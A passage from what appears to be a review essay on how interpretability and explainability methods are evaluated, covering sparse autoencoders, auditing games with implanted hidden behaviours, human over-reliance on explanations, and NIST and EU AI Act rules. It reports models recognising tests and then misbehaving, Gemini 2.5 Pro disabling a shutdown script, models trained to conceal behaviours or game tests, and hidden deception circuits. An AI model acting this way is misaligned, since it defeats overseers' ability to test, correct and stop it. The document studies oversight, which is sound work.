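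Less extreme SAEs can also mislead the people who interpret them. The penalty on active features encourages an SAE to merge ideas that often occur together. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" might be active on only 95% of words that start with S, because another feature has absorbed the rest. An auditor who relied on the feature's label would miss the remaining 5% without knowing it.

*SAEBench* therefore adds other tests. In one, a language model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict which passages activate that feature. This resembles forward simulation, but it tests whether the description fits one feature, not whether it helps anyone understand the model's behaviour. Another test trains a classifier on biased data in which, for example, all the doctors are men. It then deletes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias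 disappears. Across more than 200 SAEs, higher scores on the usual measures did not reliably mean higher scores on the added tests. The Matryoshka SAE did slightly worse than other designs on the usual measures but was clearly better at separating concepts.

The added tests also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of them and concluded that researchers should stop using two, including the one about biased classifiers. At some settings, SAEs scored worse on both the longer they had trained. Chanin could confidently distinguish four variants of one design on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those seven were the ordinary reconstruction scores. On many of the other scores, which variant did best depended on the random numbers used to start training.

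As with heatmaps, nobody knows the right answer for a real model, so some researchers have made artificial data with known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real language models may be easier or harder than this artificial data, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features.

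Even a perfect set of features might not help someone who could do the same job another way. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, relatively few researchers had rigorously compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with standard alternatives, and most had reported reconstruction error or the effect on the model's loss. This is the judgement of researchers in the field, since nobody seems to have counted the papers as Moshkovitz and colleagues did for explainable AI.

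### Comparisons with simpler methods

In 2025 several teams made the missing comparisons. To detect a concept, the main alternative they used was the linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations. For example, researchers can collect harmful and harmless requests, record the activations on each, and train the probe to tell them apart. To change a model's behaviour, they can use a steering vector, which they calculate by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt. They then add this vector to the model's activations while it runs.

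Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a research update from Google DeepMind, tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could help detect harmful intent in requests unlike those used in training. This seemed plausible because a classifier built from a few meaningful features might rely less on accidents of the training data. But the SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also take little compute. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) covers many more datasets, including cases where SAEs ought to have an advantage, and reports that earlier evidence in their favour, including some of the researchers' own early results, disappeared against stronger baselines.

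Results on steering are less settled. *AxBench* (2025) reports that simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering language models. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same benchmark to argue that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. A poor result for a tool or a baseline can therefore reflect how researchers used it.

The comparisons also favour the baselines by starting from a known concept. A probe needs labelled examples of that concept, whereas an SAE finds features without labels. Neel Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that, in his Google DeepMind team's experience, SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of but do worse than probes and steering vectors when the concept is known. A probe is therefore probably the better choice for detecting harmful requests, while an SAE might still help an investigator who has no idea why a model is misbehaving.

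### Google DeepMind's change of approach

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and now regrets how it measured progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why. The team had found designs with less reconstruction error, but it could not say what a lower but nonzero error meant, or how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. It learned far more by trying SAEs on specific tasks. The team has since given up its aim of near-complete reverse-engineering of networks, and it measures progress on what it calls proxy tasks.

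A proxy task here is a task that researchers can test on today's models and that stands in for a goal they have for future ones. The team starts with the goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone is testing them, then finds a current model that behaves this way and measures whether a method prevents it. The team tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only if those fail. Researchers who prefer to follow their curiosity can do so for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, and should then look for a task that shows whether they have found anything real.

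The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then recognised tests less often and misbehaved in about 8% of cases. SAEs did no better than this simple method. DeepMind's researchers note that the vector might have contained something that caused misbehaviour, though they doubt it.

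Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. DeepMind researchers investigated by reading the model's written reasoning, without needing to examine its activations. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

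This change resembles the one Hullman wanted in explainable AI, since both would have researchers name a task before they claim success. But not every proxy task checks whether an explanation is effective. For example, steering a model away from recognising that it is being tested shows that a method can change behaviour, but doesn't require anyone to read or understand an explanation.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a personal blog post, makes the main objection: a method can improve a safety score without teaching researchers anything about the model, and it can reveal something real without beating a simple baseline. If only the score decides which projects continue, research that produces understanding may be dropped. DeepMind's researchers accept part of this. They warn that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit statements such as "I should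 lie now", and then miss real deception.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers who don't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working. He compares this to repairing software by changing settings until the fault goes away. He also argues that the more ambitious work does have good feedback. For instance, researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations and see how much worse the model performs. He says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement. One commenter replied that no person could ever fully understand a large model, and that a more modest goal would be hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one.

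David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) makes a broader case for research without an immediate use. Bau points out that Galileo had no practical reason to turn a telescope towards the sky. DeepMind's researchers want part of the field to continue such work, but they think curiosity-driven projects are already over-represented because researchers enjoy them.

The objection is strongest for tasks that only require changing the model's behaviour. It is weaker for tasks that require finding or predicting something about the model, because these are harder to do well without learning anything. DeepMind recommends several tasks of the second kind, such as finding a model's hidden goal or predicting which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. Researchers are now studying both in large experiments.

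### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. If investigators succeed more often with a tool than without it, the tool has provided uplift. The game has a known right answer, which investigations of real models usually lack.

In an early game, three of four teams of people found that a model had a hidden aim of exploiting the system that graded it. DeepMind's researchers admire this study but point out that the teams had a dataset that included the suspicious documents used to train the model, so some successful solutions amounted to a clever text search. Games with people are also hard to repeat, because nobody can play again after learning the answer.

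Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the people with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using either a milder method or one that explicitly penalised confessions.

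The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if a second language model judged that any of them matched the hidden behaviour. It made 16 attempts on each target in each of 13 conditions, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
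|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, written in bulk by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Conversations in which the target writes the user's next message, set up by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Opening words that the target must continue, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
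| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work only through the model's inputs and outputs. Five tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. On the hardest type, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

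Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by checking whether their output contained strong evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. This resembles the gap between correctness and usefulness, because a tool can reveal a real signal without leading its user to the right answer.

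Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted it. With the Petri summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as usual and spent much of that effort on ideas from the summaries. Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then pursued.

In other cases the agent saw the evidence but didn't understand what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The SAE showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. SAEs did help with a model biased against AI regulation, raising the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. Two of the tools that need no access to activations raised this to 15.

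Claude Haiku 4.5 is not a strong investigator by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. But a better agent would also do better without tools, so the uplift from tools may not grow.

### Behaviour that nobody implanted

An auditing game shows whether a tool can find something researchers planted in a model. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether tools also help explain behaviour that arose on its own. Its system, CHIVE, finds odd responses to real users' prompts and runs experiments to identify their causes.

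In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain some code containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Gemma gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30, which indicates that the original names had caused it.

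CHIVE collects 30 responses to each prompt, and a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviour. Opus then edits the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 ways for the evaluation data, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Finally, a separate judge checks whether the experiments support the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results and don't treat the written explanation as the truth.

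The researchers used these results to write counterfactual claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it had changed it by 15 or less, and left out anything in between. The false claims are hard to dismiss because Opus had thought each edit promising enough to test. After removing vague, confounded and unrepeatable cases, the researchers had 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

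The tools' user was another AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8. It read the conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target's activations:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The agent chose part of the conversation and asked whatever it liked.
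- A natural-language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary sentences. The agent could request descriptions at up to 32 points in the text per call.
- The SAE listed the 15 most active features, with their labels, at up to 32 points per call.

The agent could not edit the prompt or alter the activations, because that would have meant running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

The table gives the results for Gemma, including repeats that used two other companies' models as the agent. The score is the chance that the agent rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect judgement would score 1.

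| Agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and two of them made Gemini much worse. The results for Qwen3-8B were similar. Karvonen and colleagues found no improvement when they tried fewer or more tool calls, different amounts of output, and better instructions, or when they left another Claude model running overnight to search for settings that worked.

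The tools changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 8–16% of claims, usually towards "this edit will make no difference". With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false claims, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In one case the tool's output led the agent, Opus, to a wrong prediction. Gemma had looked up a streamer called "xqc", whom the user never mentioned, because it had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The tool's descriptions were about famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and predicted that changing the default would have no effect. Without the tool, Opus had noticed where the name came from.

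The tools' output usually included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints of a connection were more common. A judge found at least one for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding the hints to what Opus had already inferred from the conversation improved its score by only 0.001.

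### Why implanted behaviour is easier to find

Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with earlier auditing games, in which the same kinds of tools clearly helped investigators. They think the difference comes from how researchers implant a behaviour. Training a model on a narrow set of examples leaves traces in its activations, even in unrelated conversations. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, for example, an investigator can list the concepts active just before the model replies and find the secret by picking out the one that appears nowhere in the conversation.

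The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. In one case, the user's code contained the names "max" and "min". A tool that reports concepts related to maximum and minimum values adds nothing here, because the investigator can already see the names and needs to know whether they caused the model's mistake.

This explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of study also involve different tasks. In an auditing game, the task is to find a model's hidden behaviour, while in CHIVE the behaviour is given and the task is to judge whether an edit would change it. A tool might be good at the first task and bad at the second, even on the same model. A fairer comparison would use both tasks for both kinds of behaviour. The contrast is also less sharp than it seems, because SAEs helped little in AuditBench, where every behaviour was implanted.

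Nanda and others could reply that CHIVE tests the wrong skill, because these tools are meant to suggest explanations, not to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. There were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Still, the results are a reason to ask what an investigator would have thought of without the tool.

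The null result has other limits. Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviours that could be explained by editing the prompt, which anyone with access to the model can do without a tool. They want tools for questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether a model recognised that it was being tested without saying so. A tool that fails on the easier questions will probably fail on the harder ones, but the result doesn't show that it does. Nobody knows the highest score an agent could have reached without running the experiments, either. All three tools read activations, so methods that trace how a model calculates its output might do better.

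### AI agents as the users of explanations

This kind of evaluation would be very expensive with human experts. CHIVE's investigations cost about $1–2 each at a leading model's prices, not counting running the target, and a full set of more than 1,700 cost about $3,300. Cheaper models can do the work for less than a tenth of the price. Other researchers can reuse the claims, so testing a new tool requires only the agent's calls. Checking a tool's effectiveness is therefore now nearly as convenient as computing a deletion score, at least when the user is an AI agent.

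Agents also avoid some practical problems of human studies. The same agent can judge a claim with and without a tool and remember nothing of its first attempt, so practice and tiredness don't affect the comparison. The simulated users that researchers trained for older explanation methods learned from thousands of examples to ignore an unhelpful tool. A general-purpose agent has not had that training, so such a tool can distract or mislead it, as happened with Gemini.

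However, 1,294 judgements by Opus give a precise result for Opus but little evidence of how other users vary. Adding GPT-5.5 and Gemini brings the number of users to three, the same as in the Feedzai experiment.

Whether the lack of human participants matters depends on who will use the tool. AI companies already have agents investigate their models, and an experiment with agents tests the intended users of a tool built for them. If the tool is meant for human auditors, the same experiment could overestimate or underestimate how much it helps. A person may be worse than Opus at spotting a stray default setting in a long prompt, and so gain more from a tool that points to it. But a person would also tire of reading feature labels at 160 points in a conversation, and may put too much trust in a fluent description of a model's "thoughts".

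In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to other language models, which had to predict the effects of edits. Because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong, they misled strong readers, though they helped weak ones. Since two language models can react in opposite ways to the same explanation, testing an explanation on an agent does not reliably show whether it would help a person.

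Agents also can't show whether a tool leaves people understanding more about AI. An auditor who hands the whole investigation to an agent may get the right answer without learning anything. Bau considers improving people's understanding of AI the most important purpose of interpretability research and says the field does too little of it.

Researchers could find out how well agents stand in for people by giving both the same claims, with and without the same tools. CHIVE's claims are public, and the right answers are known. As with the fraud panel, detecting a modest improvement could take more than 100 people per condition. If the tools that helped agents also helped people, later studies could test mostly with agents and use people to confirm the results.

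## What the imbalance means for safety claims and rules

Developers and regulators often treat explanations as a safety measure, arguing that people can oversee a system better if they know the reasons for its decisions. This can be true, but it depends on several conditions, and the most common tests in XAI research examine only one of them.

### From an explanation to a safer system

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that reads chest X-rays and shows a heatmap with each result. The supplier claims the system is safer because its decisions can be explained. For the heatmaps to prevent harm, five things have to be true.

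| Condition | In the hospital | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is faithful | The heatmap marks the areas that drove the result | Correctness checks, such as deletion scores |
| It covers the dangerous behaviour | Heatmaps can reveal the faults that would harm patients | Tests on systems with known faults |
| The overseer understands it | The radiologist can tell that the system relied on a stamp in the corner | Forward simulation, or questions about what the system did |
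| The overseer acts on it | The radiologist rejects more wrong results without rejecting more right ones | An experiment with and without heatmaps |
| All this holds in deployment | It still works on a busy night, with a new scanner | Measurements from real use |

Most published evidence on AI explanations concerns faithfulness. Some user studies test understanding, and a few, such as the Feedzai experiments, test whether explanations change decisions. Published evidence from deployment is even rarer.

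A strong result on one condition can't make up for weak results on the others. Suppose an explanation has a 0.9 chance of being faithful, an overseer has a 0.5 chance of understanding a faithful explanation, and an overseer who understands it has a 0.5 chance of acting on it correctly. The chance that all three happen is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225. Making every explanation faithful would raise this only to 0.25, while increasing the chance of understanding from 0.5 to 0.7 would raise it to 0.315. Accounting for coverage and deployment would lower all these figures further.

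These numbers are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that a failed explanation has no effect, but a failed explanation can do harm by persuading an overseer to accept a mistake.

### Explanations that make people more compliant

Designers hope that people who see a bad explanation will reject the bad advice that comes with it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people online. Some participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test.

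Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In earlier studies that reported benefits from explanations, the AI had been much better than the people it advised, so anything that made people more obedient would have improved their results. In the experiment with anaesthetists described earlier, for instance, the doctors scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the AI's predictions and explanations, but the AI scored 0.81 by itself. (On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.)

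On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted reached 88%. Across the three tasks, no explanation, even one written by experts, significantly improved on showing just the answer and confidence.

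These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With books, though, people who saw the explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes unaided, and so learned to rely on the AI less.

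Participants' accounts suggest that few used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. In the 409 written responses that Bansal and colleagues analysed, 138 people said they had used the explanations, but only 17 said they had used them this way.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. In the experiment, 240 people assessed used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw a separate assessment based on each source, some saw written explanations, and some saw both. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. Participants still followed the advice more often when they saw the assessments agree, and seeing them disagree made no difference. Explanations made decisions more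 accurate by making people follow the advice more often, not by helping them catch mistakes.

Explanations can raise people's accuracy while making their oversight of an AI worse, as some made-up figures show. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice that is right 75% of the time. Without explanations, people accept 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 90% and 50%. Their accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, but the share of the AI's mistakes that they catch falls from 60% to 50%. If the AI were right only 25% of the time on unfamiliar cases, the same change in behaviour would lower people's accuracy from 65% to 60%.

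Mishra and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone.

### When explanations help people catch mistakes

People don't always follow explained advice blindly. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task alone, many people will accept the AI's answer without checking it. The researchers think this explains some of the earlier disappointing results.

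They tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. People with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people without them when the mazes were harder, but about as many when the mazes were easy. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. In another of the studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

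These results show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but a maze is an unusually favourable case because anyone can confirm a route by following it. The fraud analyst's list, by contrast, shows why the score is high but gives no quick way to confirm that the buyer is a thief. An explanation may therefore improve safety more by making the answer easy to check than by describing the model accurately.

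Sources cited in a chatbot's answer can work this way. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. A reader can use a source to check a claim without knowing how the model produced it, though junk sources and broken links presumably won't help.

Designers can also make people think before they accept advice, for example by making them wait for the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced people's reliance on wrong predictions, but also on right ones. People performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so designers who relied on a satisfaction survey would have chosen a less safe design.

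### Human oversight as a safeguard

A human overseer adds safety only by catching mistakes that would otherwise get through. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases and the overseer catches 60% of its mistakes, 2% of all cases still go wrong. If explanations make its advice more persuasive and the overseer catches only 50%, the figure rises to 2.5%, even though the oversight may look more thorough.

The Feedzai experiment is weak evidence of this problem. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone, but only 38% to 41% when they also saw a real explanation. With about 75 frauds in each condition, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. But there is no sign in the data that explanations helped the analysts catch more fraud.

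Overseers also need to find out when they were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to an AI adviser over repeated conversations. Participants learned how far to trust the adviser only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded people as well as one that had always been right. Many real overseers get little feedback. A loan officer, for example, may never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

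An organisation could measure its oversight by planting known mistakes among ordinary cases and counting how many the overseers catch, with and without explanations. Telling the overseers afterwards which mistakes they missed would also give them the feedback they lack. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50% takes about 384 mistakes per condition, if the decisions are independent. A system that is wrong 5% of the time would have to handle nearly 7,700 cases to make that many mistakes on its own, so planting them would save a lot of work. The organisation would have to correct every planted mistake before it could affect a patient or customer.

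### What NIST's principles cover

Official guidance recognises that faithfulness and understanding are different things. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out principles for the US standards agency, NIST:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended users can understand the explanation.
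- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

A system can satisfy the "explanation" principle with reasons that are false or unintelligible, so the separate principles of meaning and accuracy matter. Phillips and colleagues point out that these two can conflict, since a detailed, accurate explanation may be useless to a beginner. They add that researchers are still developing ways to measure both.

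The principles do not cover how people use a system in deployment, so a system could meet all four without improving any decisions. The principle of knowledge limits may be the most useful to an overseer, because it requires the system to identify when its answers are unreliable. For example, a program for classifying birds should report that it cannot reliably classify a picture of an apple. Bansal and colleagues' results also suggest that simply showing the system's confidence can be as useful as giving an explanation.

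### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring that oversight work. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much.

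These articles address both understanding and action, and Article 14 mentions over-reliance. But neither article requires an experiment to show that explanations help overseers. Developers must include an assessment of the oversight measures in their technical documentation, but they could write one without testing the measures on anyone.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them and that they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike NIST's principles, Article 86 has no separate requirement that explanations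 accurately reflect how the system works.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. Researchers could test this by showing people made-up loan refusals, some containing an error, and measuring how often they find and challenge the error. The article does not require such a test.

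Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet because the European Union postponed them in 2026, in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

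It is less clear when the right to explanation takes effect. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 86* places the right in Chapter IX of the Act, outside the postponed sections. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general application date, so the right appears to have applied since then. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right in practice before December 2027.

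The transparency duties that took effect in August 2026 are of a different kind. For instance, Goodwin explains that chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Knowing this doesn't help people understand why the chatbot gave a particular answer.

### Standards and people who can judge the evidence

The delay gives standards bodies time to define good evidence of oversight. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies standards and guidelines before the high-risk rules take effect. Standards bodies could ask developers to report how many mistakes overseers catch with and without explanations, or to explain why their system doesn't need such a test.

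CSET advises policymakers to invest in standards for AI safety evaluations and in a workforce that can judge how well the evaluations work in different contexts. Both are needed because a regulator who can't tell a deletion score from a test of decisions may accept either as proof of effective oversight. CSET also warns that policies for safe AI may fail if researchers understand and measure explainability in different ways.

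CSET cautions that its findings come only from research on recommendation systems, and that it doesn't know how much researchers' habits influence developers. Its review gives regulators good reason to ask what kind of test supports a safety claim, but it can't show that the makers of medical or credit systems have failed to test their explanations on users.

### Interpretability evidence in safety assessments

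AI developers also use evidence from inside their models to assess safety. In Anthropic's steering experiment, described earlier, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes misbehaved when it was less likely to recognise that it was being tested.

This evidence is directly relevant to a decision because it gives the company a reason to trust the model's earlier good results less. But it covers only the situations the researchers tried and can't show how often the unaltered model would misbehave in real use.

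Looking inside a model and finding nothing dangerous is weaker evidence of safety. Barez and colleagues warn that false confidence may be the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability. In their hypothetical example, researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and report finding no "deception circuit" (a set of connected components that produces deception), but there could be one in the other 70%.

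Suppose there was a 10% chance before the search that the model contained such a circuit, the circuit was equally likely to be anywhere in the model's computations, and the researchers would certainly recognise it if they examined it. Finding nothing in 30% of the computations lowers the chance to 0.07 ÷ 0.97, or about 7.2%. Finding nothing in 90% lowers it to about 1.1%. In practice, researchers may not know what fraction they have covered, and they can also miss something in the part they examined.

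A sparse autoencoder with a good reconstruction score doesn't remove this problem, because a feature can have a harmless label and still contribute to deception. Barez and colleagues want researchers to report exactly what they examined, for instance that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of importance scores. They also recommend combining such findings with tests of the model's behaviour.

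Interpretability tools can fail in deployment without any warning or error message. For example, a steering vector that works on test questions may have no effect on questions in another language. Barez and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep measuring how well the tools work on live data and to have other safeguards ready.

Barez and colleagues also complain that mechanistic interpretability researchers often show that their outputs are understandable but pay less attention to whether they are faithful. This complaint and the usual criticism of XAI can both be right, although they seem contradictory. A sensible-looking feature label is only plausible, so a paper that relies on such labels may have tested neither faithfulness nor usefulness. The evaluation framework that Barez and colleagues propose includes both. One of its measures is how much more often people fix a model's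 errors with an explanation than without one.

### What expert auditors need

One could reply that safety work depends on expert auditors, who need faithfulness most. An auditor has the time and training to learn to read accurate output that is hard to follow, but could waste weeks on output that is convincing and false. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* supports part of this argument. It holds that people use explanations to understand how the model reached its decision, rather than to be persuaded that the decision was right, and it treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

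The earlier calculation also partly supports this reply. Suppose expert auditors have a 0.9 chance of understanding a faithful explanation and a 0.9 chance of then acting on it correctly. Raising the chance of faithfulness from 0.9 to 1 would increase the overall chance from about 0.73 to 0.81. That gain is more than three times the gain for the overseers in the first example, so faithfulness helps more when people are better able to understand explanations and act on them.

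Auditors would still have to choose among the conflicting criteria for faithfulness that Shanklin and colleagues describe, and the right choice depends on what the auditors want to find out.

It is also unclear whether real auditors do well enough to justify the 0.9 figures. In AuditBench, the AI investigators sometimes failed to identify a hidden behaviour even when they had strong evidence of it. Human experts may do better, but their training alone doesn't prove it. Researchers could test this by giving auditors models with known faults, with and without the explanations, and counting the faults they find.
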